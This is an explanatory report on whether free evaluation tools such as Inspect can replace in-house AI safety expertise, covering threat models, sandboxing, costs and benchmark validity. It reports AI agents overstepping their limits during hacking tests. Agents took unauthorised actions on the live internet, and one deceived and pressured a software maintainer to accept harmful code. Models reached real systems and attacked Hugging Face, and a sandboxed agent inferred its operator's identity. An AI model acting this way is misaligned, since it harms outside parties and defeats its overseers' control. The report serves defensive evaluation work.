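# Can public evaluation tools replace in-house AI safety expertise?

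## What does testing an AI model for danger involve, and who lacks the staff to do it?

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Safety evaluations check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, or whether it misleads its users. The companies that make the most capable models employ specialist teams for this work, and some governments run their own testing institutes. Several of these groups, along with nonprofits and smaller firms, give away software, ready-made tests and instructions for running evaluations. Any developer can download these public evaluation tools, but people who build and study them disagree about how much they help a developer with few or no safety specialists.

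Researchers test both a model's abilities, which they call "capabilities", and its behavioural tendencies, which they call "propensities". For example, a capability test of a coding model might provide a server with a known flaw and record whether the model can break in. A propensity test might give the model a programming job that it cannot finish honestly and record whether it admits this or fakes the result.

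Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, set out how much each sort of test can prove. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability to do so. The tester learns much less from a failure, since a better prompt or more training might have brought success. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. The researchers are more pessimistic about tests of behaviour. A tester can create a situation in which the model could do harm apparently unseen, but a model that behaves well there may simply have recognised the test. Such tests are still worth running because they can catch a model misbehaving.

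Tests of ability matter more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Refusing harmful requests is a behaviour, and users can train it away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to switch off their safeguards.

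### The work in six steps

An evaluation that ends in a decision has six steps: choose the danger, choose or build the test, elicit the model's abilities, run the test safely, interpret the results, and decide what to do. All six appear in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name in February 2025. The paper presents early thinking, but the large government team behind it had already tested models for several companies.

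A developer testing an AI model for danger needs a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with the AI model, by what steps, and what the AI model adds. A threat model for hacking might describe a petty criminal who can already buy attack software and wants help adapting it. The AI Security Institute thought threat models indispensable because nobody can turn a test score into an assessment of risk without one. It also found them awkward to develop, because detailed ones often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

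Testers choose a test based on the threat model. A set of questions takes few resources to run, especially if a judge model (an AI model that scores another model's answers) does the marking. Agent tasks are more involved. The tester puts the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and sets it a job such as finding a piece of text on a target computer. Domain experts can also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with and without the model so that the tester can see how much it helps. The institute allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, including quality checks and a report, and several weeks for the most thorough work with experts. Those figures exclude the time the institute spends designing the tests beforehand.

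Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. A test with too little elicitation can badly underestimate a model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit a common type of memory flaw in software. It succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

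Someone then has to run the test without letting the model do damage. The usual precaution is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes can fail even at the richest companies. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

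To interpret a score, the tester has to compare it with what people or other models achieve on the same task, and check that the judge model grades as a human expert would. Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, help the tester see why it succeeded or failed. The last step is deciding whether to release the model, delay it, add safeguards or test further. The institute wanted to settle in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and the largest companies have written such rules into their safety frameworks. In practice, testers repeat these steps, since a worrying result from a quick test is a reason to run a slower one.

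### What in-house expertise consists of

In-house safety expertise means staff who can choose, run and judge safety tests, and whose advice reaches those who decide on release. One person rarely covers all of this. Machine-learning engineers get the tests running and do much of the elicitation. Testers need statistics to judge whether a difference between two models on a few dozen questions is real or due to chance. Knowledge of the particular danger informs the threat model and the interpretation of transcripts. This knowledge does not carry over from one danger to the next. Skill in hacking, for example, does not give someone expertise in biological viruses. Someone also needs enough authority to stop or delay a release.

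Any developer that trains models already has the engineering skills, and probably some of the statistics. Knowledge of the dangers themselves is harder to find. Anthropic used nine experts in biology and two in chemistry for just one part of its tests of a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine AI companies. A developer also needs someone with the authority to act on the results, and spending more does not solve that. The panel criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its safety advisers, and the index could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. A small company may do better here, if only because the engineer who ran the test can speak directly to the chief executive.

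### Who lacks it

Counts of safety staff are rare. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff work in teams focused on AI safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai describes that team's work as immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that get around a model's refusals.

Published evaluations are easier to count. Z.ai is a non-frontier developer, an organisation that builds or substantially modifies AI models but does not make the most capable ones. For Z.ai and three others, the index records the following, from public documents up to 3 June 2026 and the survey:

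| Developer and model | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Safety framework | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | No survey reply |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | No survey reply |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | No survey reply |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | One hacking-related score, with no risk assessment | None | "10+" |

Z.ai's entry in the index shows that a developer can run a test without evaluating the danger. The company reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of finding weaknesses in real software. It presents the score as a measure of skill, and the index found no published view on whether a model with that score is safe to release.

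Wider surveys of open-weight models found similar gaps. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025, one from each developer. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of tampering, which check what a model can do after someone has altered it for harmful ends. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 75.2% had some safety field in their documentation, but it often held only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested the model. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

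None of this proves a shortage of staff. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may use safeguards they do not report. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are also among the nine developers that reported no tampering tests, and a lack of researchers is unlikely to be the reason. There are also counterexamples, such as Thinking Machines Lab, whose *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing of its open-weight model Inkling. The evidence covers well-known developers far better than small ones, so it is only a reasonable guess that a company of a few dozen people has fewer safety specialists than Z.ai.

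### Why these developers matter

Thin testing matters more because weaker models are only months behind the best ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched the strongest closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older.

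The AI Security Institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises. It also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' abilities, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research puts the lag on offensive hacking at about 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to put the lag in general performance at four to eight months. The models become outdated quickly. By September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) already listed GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among the leaders.

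Refusals offered little protection in the institute's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but testers got past these refusals by asking again. It also cost only $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar skill, on tasks that both models always solved.

The developer's own tests matter even more when a model's weights will be public. A company that keeps its weights private can patch or withdraw a dangerous model, but copies of public weights stay in circulation whatever the developer later learns. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason every check before release counts for more. This affects small companies too, because open-weight models often pass through many developers, each modifying the last version. A firm that could never train a near-frontier model from scratch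 can start from one, train it further and release the result.

### What "substitute" can mean

The case for free tools starts from the shortage of specialists. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) presents Aymara AI, an automated testing product from Contreras's own company. Contreras writes, without giving a count, that "most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise", and wants tools that are "accessible to developers without deep AI safety expertise". *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents free software for measuring what open-weight models can do once their safeguards are removed. The paper argues that an open toolkit is needed because public information does not suggest that the leading open-weight developers test rigorously.

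Sceptics think the hard part is finding the dangers, which takes skill and imagination that no evaluation package contains. On misuse, Barnett and Thiergart write that "evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities". A closed developer can get that advantage from privileged access, for example to a version of the model without safety training. An open-weight developer loses most of this advantage because attackers get the same weights and can remove the safety training themselves. It must then rely on its evaluators' skill and imagination, and it may have the least of these to spare.

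Many toolmakers hold some of both views. The AI Security Institute built Inspect, a free evaluation framework that runs tests on a model, scores the answers and keeps the records. But in the document describing Inspect, it writes that "strong claims should not be drawn directly from automated testing in isolation". Contreras advertises a product that needs no hand-made data to start, yet supplied hand-written example prompts for three of the study's ten subjects, and detailed extra instructions for one of them.

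People disagree partly because "substitute" can mean three different things. The strongest claim is that tools replace experts, so that a team with no specialists reaches the decision specialists would have reached. A weaker claim is that tools let fewer or less skilled people do the work, perhaps with an expert to check the threat model or a doubtful result. The weakest claim is that tools only make experts faster, which does not help a company that has none. It is easy to confuse evidence for one claim with evidence for another. If a government institute saves a month by using its own software, that supports the claim about speed but does not show what a newcomer would achieve with the same software.

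A hypothetical company illustrates the three claims. It has 30 employees, none of them a safety specialist, and is about to release an open-weight model that is good at coding. The chief executive has already promised customers a release date, and two engineers are free for two weeks to test the model. By the AI Security Institute's timings, that is long enough to run a round of automated tests and write a report if someone else has already designed the tests, but too short for the most thorough work with outside experts. The engineers can run models and write scaffolds, but neither has ever broken into a network.

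## What do the free tools supply, and how much work do they save?

The company's two engineers would probably start with Inspect, an evaluation framework that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered for free since May 2024. It installs with one command and works with models from the main commercial providers and open-weight models on a company's own machines. Some other free tools do narrower jobs. Petri uses AI models to probe another model's behaviour, and garak tries known attacks on a language model.

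### One question's path through Inspect

An Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset is a table of questions with their correct answers. The solver is the procedure for getting the model's answer, and the scorer marks that answer.

The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* includes a walkthrough of a small test based on the Sally-Anne test from psychology. In the original, a child watches one character move an object while another is away, and has to say where the absent character will look for it. In one question from the Inspect version, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the dataset gives the answer as "pantry".

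Inspect uses the question as the prompt and keeps the answer for scoring. The solver in this example has three stages. It adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the prompt to the model and collects its reply, and then asks the model to criticise and improve that reply. The scorer gives the final reply and the correct answer to a judge model, which decides whether they agree. A judge is useful because the model may answer in a paragraph, and a simple text comparison could mark that wrong even if the answer is correct. Inspect repeats these steps for every row of the table, calculates the overall score and saves a log of the prompts, replies and marks. The program that sets this up is under twenty lines long.

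The example also has a weakness that the software cannot detect. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so the question does not require the model to reason about a false belief. The other question printed in the documentation asks where some boots were at the beginning, which tests memory. Questions like these can be useful as controls, but a model could answer both correctly without the ability the test is named after, and Inspect would still produce a score.

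A hacking test has the same parts in a more complex setup. Each row of the dataset describes a challenge, and the correct answer is a piece of text hidden on a target computer. The solver is a scaffold, and Inspect supplies tools for running code, editing text, operating a computer, and searching and browsing the web. The model's commands run inside a sandbox. The scorer may only need to check whether the model found the hidden text. Engineers can also limit how long a run lasts, set rules for approving the model's actions, or have a person attempt the same task for comparison.

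Most programmers could write the sweater test in an afternoon without Inspect. Inspect saves much more work on the hacking test, where someone would otherwise have to build the scaffold, the sandbox and the logging.

### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

The engineers do not have to write the hacking challenges either. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, has more than 200 tests that other people have already adapted to run in Inspect. AISI created it with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The collection includes Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with tools will carry out harmful requests. It is still changing, and the package page for AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, labels it a beta version.

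Not all of the collection's 200 tests are tests for danger. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the collection's maintainers, lists nine categories from a time when it held just over 70 tests. Two of them, cybersecurity and safeguards, are plainly about safety. The other seven are agents, assistants, coding, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tasks and reasoning. A test in those seven can still bear on a danger, as a science exam does on biological weapons, but someone has to make the connection.

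Serious testing also needs computers, secure networks and a way to control spending. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes how AISI provides these and links to the code where possible. The playbook has five layers, and users can adopt one without the rest. The last column of this table is an estimate of what the 30-person company would need.

| Layer | What it covers | Use to the company |
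|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, and ways to make tests repeatable and comparable | Essential |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work | Essential for the hacking test |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and commercial models, for auditing and cost control | Minor, unless it pays for an outside judge model |
| Run | The researcher's working platform, with machines, data and computing power | Minor for two people who already train models |
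| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models | Only if its model is too big for its own machines |

Much of the playbook addresses problems that a two-person team is too small to have. The company most needs the first two layers, and it can get both for free.

### The case for sharing tools

The best evidence that Inspect saves work is that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, chose it over its own framework. Apollo had spent about a year developing that framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would build all new evaluations in Inspect. Apollo accepted several drawbacks, which it lists in the announcement, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It would lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and possibly spend weeks moving its old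 tests across.

Apollo Research wrote that it expected Inspect to add "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes for agents. When AISI quotes that phrase, it reads as a description of features Inspect already had. The estimate of months was a forecast by experienced engineers, and nobody measured the actual saving. The forecast is plausible, since AISI released a sandboxing toolkit for Inspect in August 2025.

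METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. A member of its technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. AISI says other government institutions, which it doesn't name, have adopted both Inspect and the sandboxing tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a likely user, since it works closely with AISI. AISI lists a July 2026 joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

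Shared code can also make results more accurate. When AISI launched Inspect Evals in November 2024, it noted that organisations often struggled to implement tests and lacked shared standards of measurement. Mistakes in home-made tests for dangerous abilities are especially worrying because many of them make the model look safer than it is. For example, if a model fails a hacking challenge because a command in the sandbox does not work, the engineers may conclude that it cannot hack. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and when one of them fixes a fault like this, everyone who updates gets the fix.

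### Who uses them

All these named users are expert testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists the spread of AISI's tools as one of the institute's successes and describes the adopters as AI safety nonprofits. AISI says companies use Inspect too, but none of its examples is a small developer. None of these accounts documents a company without safety staff using Inspect to decide whether to release a model.

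Such companies may well exist. Anyone can download Inspect without telling AISI, and a small firm has little reason to publish an article about its choice of testing software. AISI wants them as users, since it wrote the playbook partly for "a single researcher running their first evaluation". But the testimony from Apollo and METR supports only the claim that tools make experts faster. Both organisations already knew what they wanted to test and could recognise a result that looked wrong.

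Apollo also had help that a newcomer may not get. Inspect's developers often gave Apollo's staff good answers within minutes or hours, and had some requested features ready the next morning. Inspect was six months old at the time, and Apollo was a heavy user with needs much like AISI's. A 30-person company with a beginner's question would probably have to rely more on the documentation.

### What the maintainers check by hand

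Abbas and colleagues describe eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, and their account gives a better idea of what can go wrong for a beginner. Most tests start as a research paper with accompanying code, which a volunteer rewrites for Inspect. The volunteer then runs a leading model on part of the test and compares the score with the published one. If the two scores differ by more than 5%, somebody has to find out why.

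This happened fairly often, usually because the original researchers had not published their exact settings, such as the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The maintainers also found bugs in the original code. A match within 5% is therefore reassuring about the volunteer's work but is little evidence that the original test was any good.

Reviewers also read logs by hand to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. They look for broken tools, which lower scores, and for models that exploit the scoring, which raise them. When a model completes no tasks on an agent test, contributors must read the logs to make sure that it is not failing over something obvious and fixable. Someone has to repeat the manual checks every time the code for a test changes.

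A company that downloads a test benefits from this work, but it still has to read some logs itself because the maintainers checked the test with different models. Suppose the company's coding model writes its commands in a slightly different format from the one the scaffold requires. The model could score zero on every hacking challenge because none of its commands ran. An engineer who opened a few logs would see the same error message repeatedly and would not need to know anything about hacking to recognise the problem, though some failures are harder to spot.

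The maintainers also give some statistical recipes that an engineer can follow. They warn against trusting a single run, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many times to repeat a test, they try 100 random questions ten times each and measure two things. The first, $E[\sigma_i^2]$, is how much the score on one question varies between attempts, averaged over all the questions. The second, $\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$, is how much the average score varies from one question to another. The number of repeats, $K$, is large enough when

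$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$$

For example, suppose that with one attempt per question, the noise from repeated answers is 0.10 and the differences between questions contribute 0.15. Ten attempts per question would cut the noise to 0.01, and further repeats would improve the score's precision very little. To improve it further, the tester would need more questions.

Another recipe suits a company that has modified someone else's model and wants to know whether it has become more dangerous. Say that the original model gets 50 of 100 questions right and the modified version gets 58. If the engineers treat these as two unrelated scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the models question by question instead. The interval is then

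$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in score per question, $SD_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences and $N$ is the number of questions. If the two versions disagree on only 12 questions, and the modified one is right on 10 of them, the interval runs from about +1 to +15 points. The engineers now have reasonable evidence of a real increase. They got it from the same data, and needed only to know which formula to use.

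This is the best support so far for the claim that tools let less skilled people do the work. The recipes and the checked code replace some knowledge that the team would otherwise need. But the collection's maintainers acknowledge that an error in one widely used test can spread to everyone who runs it. Teams that use the same collection may also all miss the same abilities.

### What a run costs

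Abbas and colleagues ask volunteers to check a new test on the full dataset if they can afford to, and otherwise on a random sample limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. If $100 pays for 10–20% of a large set of questions, running the whole set once costs roughly $500 to $1,000 in computing, though many sets cost much less.

The best guide to the cost of testing on agent tasks is AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, in which each model made 350 attempts at short hacking tasks. That many attempts would cost about $100 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price per task and about $4,400 at Claude Opus 4.5's. The true cost would probably be higher, because those prices come from tasks that both models always solved, and the cost of an attempt can keep rising when a model gets stuck, until it reaches its limit. A company testing its own model would pay for computer time instead of a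 provider's fees, but the cost should be of a similar order of magnitude. The company could save some money with optstop, a free AISI tool that ends a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

Staff time is likely to cost more. Two engineers working for two weeks, at an assumed $4,000 each per week, would cost the company $16,000. Without Inspect and the ready-made tests, they would probably spend both weeks building software and have no results.

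Adding a test that the collection lacks takes much longer. The volunteers for Inspect Evals work in groups for five weeks, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. They spend the first week learning the process, then write a plan for review before they start on the code. They probably work part-time, so a full-time engineer might be faster, but they are only adapting existing tests. Within its two weeks, the company has time to run several existing tests but little chance of creating a good new one.

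### Running a dangerous test safely

A hacking test can also do damage, because engineers give a model tools and ask it to break into something, often with the model's safeguards turned off. AISI offers free help with containment, including the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of a sandbox. But AISI itself had a serious incident in July 2026.

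AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses for hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, which was not part of the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm, but it said that several had come close.

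Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, a count also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Because the runs were few and the conditions unusual, these figures are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere.

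None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as it usually did in hacking tests at the time, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Several other things went wrong:

- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Agents went beyond the task in some correctly configured runs too.
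- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.
- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. The actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July.

The evaluation team began looking at the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within about an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

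AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. These changes occupied several of its teams for about two months, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

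The incident could be read as a sign that a small company should not attempt this sort of test, since AISI built the tools, wrote guidelines on sandboxing and employs a security team, yet still failed to prevent it. AISI's main error was one of judgement. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Better software would not necessarily have helped. Inspect already had a mode for approving a model's actions in 2024, when Apollo listed it as one of the tool's attractions, but someone has to decide that a test needs such a control and turn it on.

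On a more hopeful reading, other testers can now avoid AISI's mistake. AISI's remedies are mostly features that engineers can build into shared tools: a sandbox that blocks the internet unless the tester gives a reason to open it, a monitor that stops an agent when it strays from the task, and a check that the task is solvable. A newcomer who downloaded such a tool would start with protections that AISI's experts lacked in July.

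Many ready-made hacking challenges work without an internet connection if the sandbox already contains the tools that the model needs. Running them offline makes the test less realistic and may underestimate the model's abilities, but it removes the route that the agents used in July. The engineers should also check that the connection is off, which they can do in minutes by trying to reach a public website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so a customer who buys or borrows a test should not assume that its supplier has checked the connection.

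Monitoring is harder to hand over because someone has to see a shared tool's alarm, understand it and have the authority to stop the test. Searching the records afterwards is a poor substitute, even for a company with Anthropic's resources. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was not discovered until August because the search had left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access.

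An agent can also learn more from its sandbox than the sandbox's owners expect. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, a sandboxed agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a human operator's identity, despite some precautions. A small company could easily leave a password or an access key where its model can find it.

The Australian government published advice on these problems, *Securing AI testing environments*, in November 2026. It tells organisations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, limit its permissions, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. AISI (2026) also concluded, in its October analysis of the incident, that the environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian guidance lists small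 and medium businesses among its audiences, but it is mainly for senior leaders such as chief information security officers, and a company of 30 people may not have one.

The company's model is probably less capable than Mythos 5, which lowers the risk for now. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind on hacking, as AISI estimated in July, small developers could be testing models about as capable as Mythos 5 by early 2027. Until shared tools include the new protections, the two engineers would do best to keep the hacking test offline and run it only while one of them is watching.

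## Who decides which dangers to test for?

Inspect runs whatever test the two engineers give it. Inspect Evals offers more than 200 tests, and the engineers have time for a handful. If they pick by browsing the list, they leave the choice of dangers to the people who wrote the tests, who knew nothing about this model or its users. The engineers could instead write a threat model first and then look for tests that fit it.

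### The parts of a threat model

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a 2025 draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers to decide which dangers to test for before they train a model. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, and later became CAISI. In the guide, a threat model describes the attacker, what the attacker wants to do, the steps that lead to harm, and how the AI model contributes.

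The petty criminal who wants help adapting attack software might plan to extort money from small businesses. He would have to find a business with outdated software, adapt an attack program to it, break in, lock the files and collect a ransom without getting caught. A coding model could help a great deal with adapting the program but very little with collecting the money. Once the engineers have written out these steps, they can see that they should test the model's ability to adapt attack code to a particular target.

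The threat model also has to record what the criminal already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. An AI model can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply the centrifuges. The explanation is almost useless to a lone amateur but could be very useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

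The last part is what the model adds to the tools people already have, which AI 800-1 calls the marginal risk. The guide shows one way to estimate this for hacking. Suppose the model could do a task that takes up 20% of the time criminals spend on each attack. They could then carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If these attacks cost victims $100 million a year, the model would add about $25 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that the true figure could be lower, because the extra victims may be harder to attack, or higher, because attacks that take less effort may attract more criminals.

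The tools people already have include other AI models. If an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 does the job as well as the company's model, releasing the company's model adds little danger, even if it scores high.

### One model, two releases

Suppose the company could publish the model's weights, as planned, or keep them private and sell access over the internet. The same model would have different threat models in each case. The entries in this table are illustrative.

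| | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main actor | A petty criminal with an ordinary account | An organised gang with an engineer who can retrain models |
| Obstacles the company controls | Refusals, monitoring and account bans | None after release |
| Most relevant test | Can testers with a customer's access get working attack code before the company notices? | Can the model break into realistic small-business systems once someone has removed its refusals and given it a good scaffold? |
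| Worrying result | Testers often succeed without triggering a ban | The model does clearly better than those already available for download, even if most attempts fail |
| Remedy for a mistake | Improve the safeguards or withdraw the model | Very little, since copies stay in circulation |

The company needs to test the model's hacking ability whether or not it plans to release the weights. If the model cannot write working attack code even without its refusals, it hardly matters whether customers can get past them. The company learns much less from testing refusals and monitoring if it releases the weights, because neither would then stop the gang.

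The same score can also imply different risks for the two releases. Suppose the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at an attack, and each attempt is independent. If the hosted service bans an account after three suspicious attempts, a criminal has about a 14% chance of succeeding before the ban ($1 - 0.95^3$). A criminal with the weights could make 50 practice attempts on their own copy of the victim's software, with about a 92% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). AI 800-1 similarly distinguishes attacks that allow many attempts from attacks on closely watched systems, which may have to work the first time.

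The engineers could probably draft both columns of the table themselves. AI 800-1 points to public catalogues of attackers' techniques, advisories about particular groups and figures for the cost of past attacks. They would find it harder to judge whether their draft is realistic, and an hour with someone who investigates break-ins for a living would probably improve it more than another day of reading.

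### Testing whatever the tool contains

A team that doesn't define its own threat model adopts the one built into its testing tool. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 tools for probing AI systems and found that each tool's design reflects assumptions about the attacker and the harm. Garak's threat model, for example, centres on attackers who use oddly formatted prompts to make a model ignore its instructions. The company could run garak on its open-weight model, get an excellent result and learn almost nothing about the risk from the gang, which can retrain the model and so doesn't need trick prompts.

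Inspect has far fewer built-in assumptions, but its users have to supply more of the test. CSET notes that teams without technical skills may therefore be limited to the threat models that toolmakers provide. The company's engineers can write code, so they have more choice.

The ready-made tests also tend to cover what researchers find easy to score. In a hacking challenge, a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. To test whether a model can talk an employee into revealing a password, researchers need an employee or a realistic simulation of one. AI 800-1 notes that automated tests of this skill are less mature. A team that chooses its tests from a catalogue is therefore more likely to test hacking, even though a criminal may find it easier to trick an employee over the phone.

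Even a test with the right name may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The question about Hannah's sweater had poor construct validity as a test of reasoning about false beliefs. A multiple-choice exam on computer security would have the same problem if it were used to test whether a model can break into computers. A model might answer every question correctly and still be unable to combine the facts into an attack.

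For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as "harmlessness", because people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data.

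Convenient data can subtly mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones. Their review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so tests for dangerous abilities could be better or worse than average.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often improve simply because models become more capable. A company could therefore mistake a more capable model for a safer one. Statistics can help to separate capability from safety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents a method that estimates a model's underlying abilities from a large collection of benchmark results. The method predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks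 better than methods based on model size. But it needs results from many models, so a company with one model would have to rely on other people's analysis.

A long list of tests also doesn't show which dangers matter most. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about making things up, and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. No questions were about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A team that judged importance by the number of questions would conclude that the main danger of AI is making things up.

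The zeros show that a company could run several of the best-known benchmarks, with a vast number of questions, and still miss some of the gravest dangers. The six benchmarks are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so other tests may still cover self-replication.

### Threat models to borrow

A small company may not have to write its threat models from scratch. A gang would misuse one company's coding model in much the same way as another's, so specialists could do most of the work once and publish it. Several organisations have published at least part of what a developer would need.

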